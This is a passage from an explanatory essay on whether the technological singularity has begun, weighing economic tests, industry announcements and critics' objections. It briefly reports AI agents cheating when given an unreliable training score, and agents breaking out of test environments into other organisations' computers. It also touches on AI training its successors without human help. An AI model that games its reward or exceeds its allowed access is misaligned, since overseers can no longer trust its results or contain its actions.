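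The argument is strongest for sciences that depend on living cells or long clinical trials. It is weaker for AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers and where AI can take over the checking as well as the inventing. Human experts would have needed years to check a proof as long as Alpöge's, but software did it in a day. People still don't understand the proof properly, and Rubinstein's draft 265-page guide relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. This lack of understanding delays mathematicians, but another AI system can use the theorem immediately, so human understanding limits the loop only if people insist on understanding the results before AI uses them.

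Several companies are betting that the remaining delays will also disappear. Discovery Loop, which former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean is launching with several colleagues, plans to use its automated research system first on the design of its own AI, according to Axios. Other weaknesses have disappeared quickly, which supports the companies' bet. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost perfect within months, and Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap in judging proposals. Fable 5 already chose correctly in 69 per cent of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

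But Lean can only confirm that a proof is correct. No program can certify that a line of research is worth pursuing, or that a model is honest even if it passes every test for deception. Where progress depends on such questions, training has no reliable score, and agents given an unreliable score may cheat, as they did in Chen's experiment.

Computing power could also slow the loop. Chen's agents could try about 150 methods for each fault because each run took half an hour on a single chip. But some ideas for training the largest models can only be shown to work at full scale, in runs that occupy a data centre for weeks, and a laboratory can do only a few of those. An AI researcher with ten times the ability would get no more of these runs, so it would have to gain its advantage by choosing better experiments. The models in TASTE and IdeaTaste were poor at that kind of choice.

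## How could anyone tell that the singularity had begun?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected people to notice symptoms before the singularity arrived. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs and leave the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, until the old warnings of mass technological unemployment came true. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would soon become commonplace. The singularity itself would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and the trigger might surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined one of them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they were only adjusting some parameters.

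The first two symptoms are easy to find in 2026, but they were also easy to find in 1993. Vinge noted then that computer-aided design and algebra programs had already taken over much low-level drudgery, and he didn't specify how high-level a job or how fast the spread of an idea would have to be to count. The evidence on jobs is also mixed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, described returning from a few months' leave to Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, and finding that some colleagues no longer wrote code but managed and checked Claude's work instead. Marcus, however, points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again.

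Vinge also predicted what would happen if no singularity was coming. In 1993, he thought hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s. In his 2005 talk, he added that large software projects would fail and that demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Demand has done the opposite, since AI companies now order chips faster than factories can make them. Hardware improvement has slowed but hasn't levelled off. According to TOP500 figures, the speed of the fastest ranked supercomputer doubled about every 12 months between June 2005 and November 2011, and about every 23 months from then until June 2026. The signs Vinge expected in hardware and demand haven't appeared, so a singularity remains possible, but this doesn't show that one has started.

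In *Signs of the singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Vinge (2008) added a fifth route to his original four. In this route, "Digital Gaia", a network of the tiny processors inside everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Vinge thought people could hardly deny this kind of singularity, because the everyday world would become so strange. The easiest route to dispute was the one in which humanity and its computer networks together become superhuman, since there might be no obvious superhuman individual.

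How useful warning signs are depends on how fast the change happens. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He thought this "hard takeoff" was possible partly because malicious software can spread so quickly, and partly because early humans changed things far faster than other animals could. A hard takeoff might have no warning signs. A "soft takeoff", which takes years, would have plenty, but people might disagree about when it began and ended. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, expected "a period, not an event". Everyone who has announced the singularity since 2025 has assumed something like Brooks's version, because no experiment has transformed the world within hours.

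### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed measurable signs of a singularity. He asked whether progress in computing and AI would make economic growth rise rapidly, and set the threshold at 20 per cent a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

Better computers can't produce such growth by themselves, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Whether they lead to it depends on how easily firms can replace those inputs with computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so their spending on it rises by 19 per cent relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.8, they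 use only 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls by 13 per cent. As computing keeps getting cheaper, it gradually comes to make up most of total costs if the elasticity is above 1, but if the elasticity is below 1, its share shrinks and further improvements eventually hardly matter.

In Nordhaus's model, output grows at the rate

α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is roughly capital's share of national income and h is the yearly improvement in the productivity of capital. If computing keeps replacing labour, α approaches 1 and labour drops out. The growth rate becomes

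h + s × Y/K

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. As computers improve, Y/K rises, so growth speeds up. With made-up starting values of 10 per cent for h, 20 per cent for s and 0.5 for Y/K, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year at first, 37 per cent after ten years and 84 per cent after twenty. Computers improve at the same steady 10 per cent throughout.

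Nordhaus also simulated an economy that still relies heavily on labour, with an elasticity of 1.25 and the same 10 per cent improvement. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages soared too, because total income grew faster than workers' share of it shrank. This economic singularity makes workers rich, which conflicts with Vinge's first symptom. Neither the presence nor the absence of falling wages or mass unemployment would therefore be a reliable sign.

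Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them mainly to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs an updated version with monthly data. The table compares his results with the lab's ratings of 1 July 2026.

| What should be happening | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, about 1 | Dropped, hard to estimate |
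| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No | Dropped, could go either way |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes, but slowly | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official figures are missing a productivity boom | No | Dropped for now, no regular data |

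Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He extended the trends in the two tests with positive results and found that growth would take about a century or more to reach his threshold. He estimated the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁸ operations per second and called cheap computers reaching it "one important milestone", because scientists would then have the raw material to work with. But none of his six tests uses that figure, so an economy could pass them all with computers far slower than a brain if those computers replaced enough labour.

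The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Only the rating for interest rates had changed since an earlier version, from neutral to mild.

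The lab simulates how far each indicator might have wandered from its 2010 level if any trend had stopped then, and counts a current value above 95 per cent of the simulations as strong evidence. An indicator that was already rising before 2010 can therefore be rated strong just because it kept rising. This is true of both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Because these rises began years before modern AI, they are poor evidence that AI has changed the economy. Haver Analytics, which tracks the share of income that goes to workers, likewise found that the widely expected AI-driven fall in that share "hasn't happened yet" as of early 2026.

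Not all economists read the figures this way. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, argued in February that productivity was taking off after growth doubled in 2025. He thinks new technologies follow a J-curve, in which firms spend years learning to use them before they see the gains. But a single good year is not unusual, and five months later his lab still found no break in productivity growth.

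A more serious weakness is that these tests rely on past data. If an intelligence explosion began inside a laboratory this week, last year's national accounts could not show it. Axios makes the related point that firms would still have to redesign how they work and people would have to decide when to trust the systems. Investment gives an earlier signal, because firms spend according to what they expect. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if the firms expect a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7 times. But this measures the firms' confidence, and firms have been wrong before.

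### The announcements of 2025 and 2026

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He based this mainly on AI's usefulness to the people who improve it. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" but granted that it was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code. He also reported that scientists had told OpenAI they were two or three times more productive. The survey of 637 scientists published the following year suggests a gain closer to a fifth.

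*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman went further on a podcast in July 2026: "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." If the takeoff had started more than a year before, it is unclear what changed at that moment.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, had been saying the same since January. In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, and Axios quotes him later adding that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That standard is too weak, because pocket calculators and chess programs surpassed people at arithmetic and chess decades ago, and Musk didn't say how many things would be enough. He also cited AI agents that had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Jon Crowcroft, the Cambridge computer scientist, blamed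 poor security, and the agents were still pursuing tasks that people had set.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful. In May 2026 he said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. This implies that the singularity hasn't arrived, so his claim is a forecast that it is close. Even Marcus called "foothills" the safer wording.

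Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, predicted in February that people would look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first of the singularity. In August, Stripe told shareholders that it had "decided" the singularity began on 1 January, according to Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?*. Stripe's main evidence was a huge increase in the rate at which people were starting firms. AI could well have caused that, since one person can now build software that used to take a team. But new firms may stay small or fail, and they can multiply for other reasons, as they did in the United States during the pandemic. Economic data can test Stripe's version of the singularity more directly than the others, and according to Stanford's July figures, output was growing at about its historical average.

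Jack Clark of Anthropic has made the fullest case that the singularity has begun. In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, he asked how to come to terms with "living through the singularity". By October he was telling an audience at the International Monetary Fund that it was here. In *Import AI 480*, he defines it as the period when scientific and technological progress outpaces people's ability to make sense of it. He gives the example of a conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. An AI research system had a complete proof on the third day of its run.

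Clark also cited test scores in the October speech. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, the best score rose from 8 per cent in January 2025 to 67.7 per cent. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2 to 94 per cent in about two years. He also described a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to score in the high eighties. When the organisers asked the physicists to check the answers marked wrong, several found subtle errors in their own calculations, and the score rose to 98 per cent.

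| Speaker | What "singularity" would have to mean | Evidence offered | Role of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A gradual acceleration in which AI helps to improve AI | More productive scientists and programmers | Cheaper computing keeps progress going |
| Musk | AI that outdoes people at many tasks | Mathematical results and security incidents | None |
| Hassabis | An event still to come | None in the remark itself | None |
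| Stripe | A sharp break in economic trends | The number of new firms | None |
| Clark | Progress too fast for people to understand | Discoveries and test scores | It limits how many AI researchers can run at once |

None of them claimed that machines had matched the brain's operations per second. Clark came closest when he discussed an old NASA paper's forecast that robots would reach the level of a lizard by 2020, a mouse by 2030, a monkey by 2040 and a human by 2050. The dates came from Moravec, who had based his forecasts on computing power. Clark judged that AI was already around monkey level, but he was rating its abilities rather than its computing power.

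Clark's definition also differs from Vinge's, which Clark quoted to the IMF and in which greater-than-human minds create still more intelligent ones. In May, Clark put the chance that AI would train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at about 60 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. His forecasts would therefore probably put the singularity, as Vinge defined it, in the future.

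Clark's own definition is closer to von Neumann's remark about progress too fast for human affairs to continue as before. Science outgrew what any one person could follow long ago, so the definition marks a change only if it means that experts as a group are falling behind in their own fields. Mathematics now has proofs that software has checked and nobody properly understands. These support Clark's case in mathematics, but he would need similar evidence from many other subjects.

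He also told the IMF that Anthropic's modelling puts US output at $44 trillion a year by 2030 if AI systems become able to do a broad range of tasks and spread quickly. Output is a little over $30 trillion today, so it would have to grow by roughly 8 or 9 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is less than half of Nordhaus's threshold. A singularity by Clark's definition could therefore occur in those four years without meeting Nordhaus's.

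### Who gains from saying so?

Most of the people making these announcements stand to profit if others believe them. Altman and Musk need investors to pay for enormous data centres. Stripe wrote its letter while buying a marketplace for AI models, and used the supposed turning point to argue that it should stay private, according to TechSpot. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026 when it published an account of how quickly Claude was taking over its engineers' work.

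But people's interests don't reliably predict what they say. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the same account, urged the whole industry to pause. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, has more reason than almost anyone to encourage excitement, but he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Critics have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting AI companies and has a bet on how quickly AI improves.

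A motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it matters less when outsiders can check that evidence. Nobody needs to trust Anthropic about a proof that other people have checked with their own software. Anthropic also says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopts and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, but outsiders can't inspect that code. Even if the figures are accurate, eight times as much code may be much less than eight times as much progress.

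### Definitions, ladders and tools

Marcus's first complaint, that none of the executives had defined the singularity, was fair in July 2026. Altman's essay describes how the singularity feels, with wonders becoming routine, but does not define it. Clark has since defined it, so the complaint no longer applies to him.

Marcus then went through the definitions he knew and found that none had been met. Technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch it off. Humans have not merged with AI, which is how Kurzweil defines the singularity. People can still see some way into the future. And AI can't do everything the best experts can, let alone far surpass them as Good required. Marcus is right about the merger and about Good's definition. His point about control is weaker, since he adds that greed keeps companies from using the switch, and people have little control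 if nobody will use it. Prediction has also become harder since he wrote. The proofs of that autumn came far sooner than professional forecasters expected. Still, the forecasters had imagined such proofs and were wrong only about the timing, which is a much milder failure than being unable to imagine what comes next.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, argue in an article republished by DT Next that current systems lack the two features they attribute to the singularity: repeated self-improvement and intelligence that exceeds ours. A language model's internal numbers are fixed before anyone uses it, so it learns nothing permanent from its work. They also argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI drafts contracts better than nearly all of us but fails at things any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent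 has no answer. They think people overlook this because the systems talk like us.

Having fixed numbers does limit a model. Bostrom, who takes the singularity much more seriously, compares using today's AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". But Good's argument only required a machine to design a better machine, not to alter itself while running. A model with fixed numbers could design a better machine by training its successor.

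The ladder objection is strong against any definition that puts the singularity at the point where machines "reach" human intelligence, and stronger still against one that uses a single number of operations per second. It is weaker against Good's definition, because a machine that beat every human at every intellectual task would be ahead on all the ladders, and nobody would have to combine them. Vinge's 2008 essay borrows an image from the economist Robin Hanson that doesn't need a ladder either. It compares the tasks only humans can do to a continent that rising water had reduced to an archipelago by the end of the 1990s. The question is then whether any such tasks will remain. An intelligence explosion could start while there were still many of them, as long as AI research was not one.

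Crowcroft objects that people have always used tools to make better tools. Nordhaus had already answered a similar objection from an early reader. Steam engines and electricity multiplied what workers could do, whereas the singularity would replace the workers' intelligence. An airline that goes from two pilots to one doubles its output per pilot, but if it goes from one to none, output per pilot has no limit. Clark compares such a change to a 3D printer that can print itself a finer print head with no outside technology. Programmers using AI agents still fit Crowcroft's description, because people remain in the process. Crowcroft agrees that AI is slowly becoming the main means of improving AI, so the disagreement is partly about whether people will ever leave the process entirely.

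### Would anyone notice?

Anil Seth, the neuroscientist who dismissed the Turing test, argues that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. In the Live Science article, he points out that an exponential curve always looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. If something doubles every year, it will be about a thousand times as large in ten years, and ten years ago it was about a thousandth of its present size. These ratios are the same whatever year it is, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are.

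Altman had written almost the same thing a year earlier, but he meant it as reassurance. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve", so the singularity arrives gradually and people adapt. That makes his opening announcement that we are past the event horizon puzzling, because a smooth curve without a tipping point has no event horizon. He could reply that some changes are real but have no exact date, such as the end of childhood. That is reasonable, but it means he can't treat one month's news as the moment the singularity arrived.

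Bostrom uses the event horizon more carefully. He suggests that people might enter the singularity while everything still seems normal, just as someone falling into a large enough black hole can cross the horizon without feeling anything, even though they can no longer get back out. This is a good answer to the argument that life is too ordinary for the singularity to have begun, but it doesn't support the claim that it has. A physicist could work out where a black hole's horizon is from its mass, since the radius is about 3 kilometres for each mass of the Sun, but nobody has a comparable formula for technology.

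However, Seth's argument applies only to curves whose doubling time stays the same. An intelligence explosion needs doubling times that shrink, as they do in the feedback equation when the exponent is above 1. On a graph where each step up the vertical axis is a doubling, steady exponential growth is a straight line and a runaway bends upwards. Several doublings, each clearly faster than the last, would be good evidence of a runaway long before historians could look back on the whole event.

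Choosing what to plot is difficult. A score of 94 per cent can't double, so scores on a single test level off near the top even if the systems taking it are improving faster than ever. Clark prefers an index that combines more than 40 tests, and he believes the growth of AI as a whole is speeding up. But ten points near the top of such an index may represent a much bigger or smaller improvement than ten near the bottom, so the curve can bend because of how its designers spaced the scores. It would be better to plot the time and money needed to complete a fixed piece of AI research. A laboratory could give each new generation of models the same project to complete without human help, and publish how long each one took.
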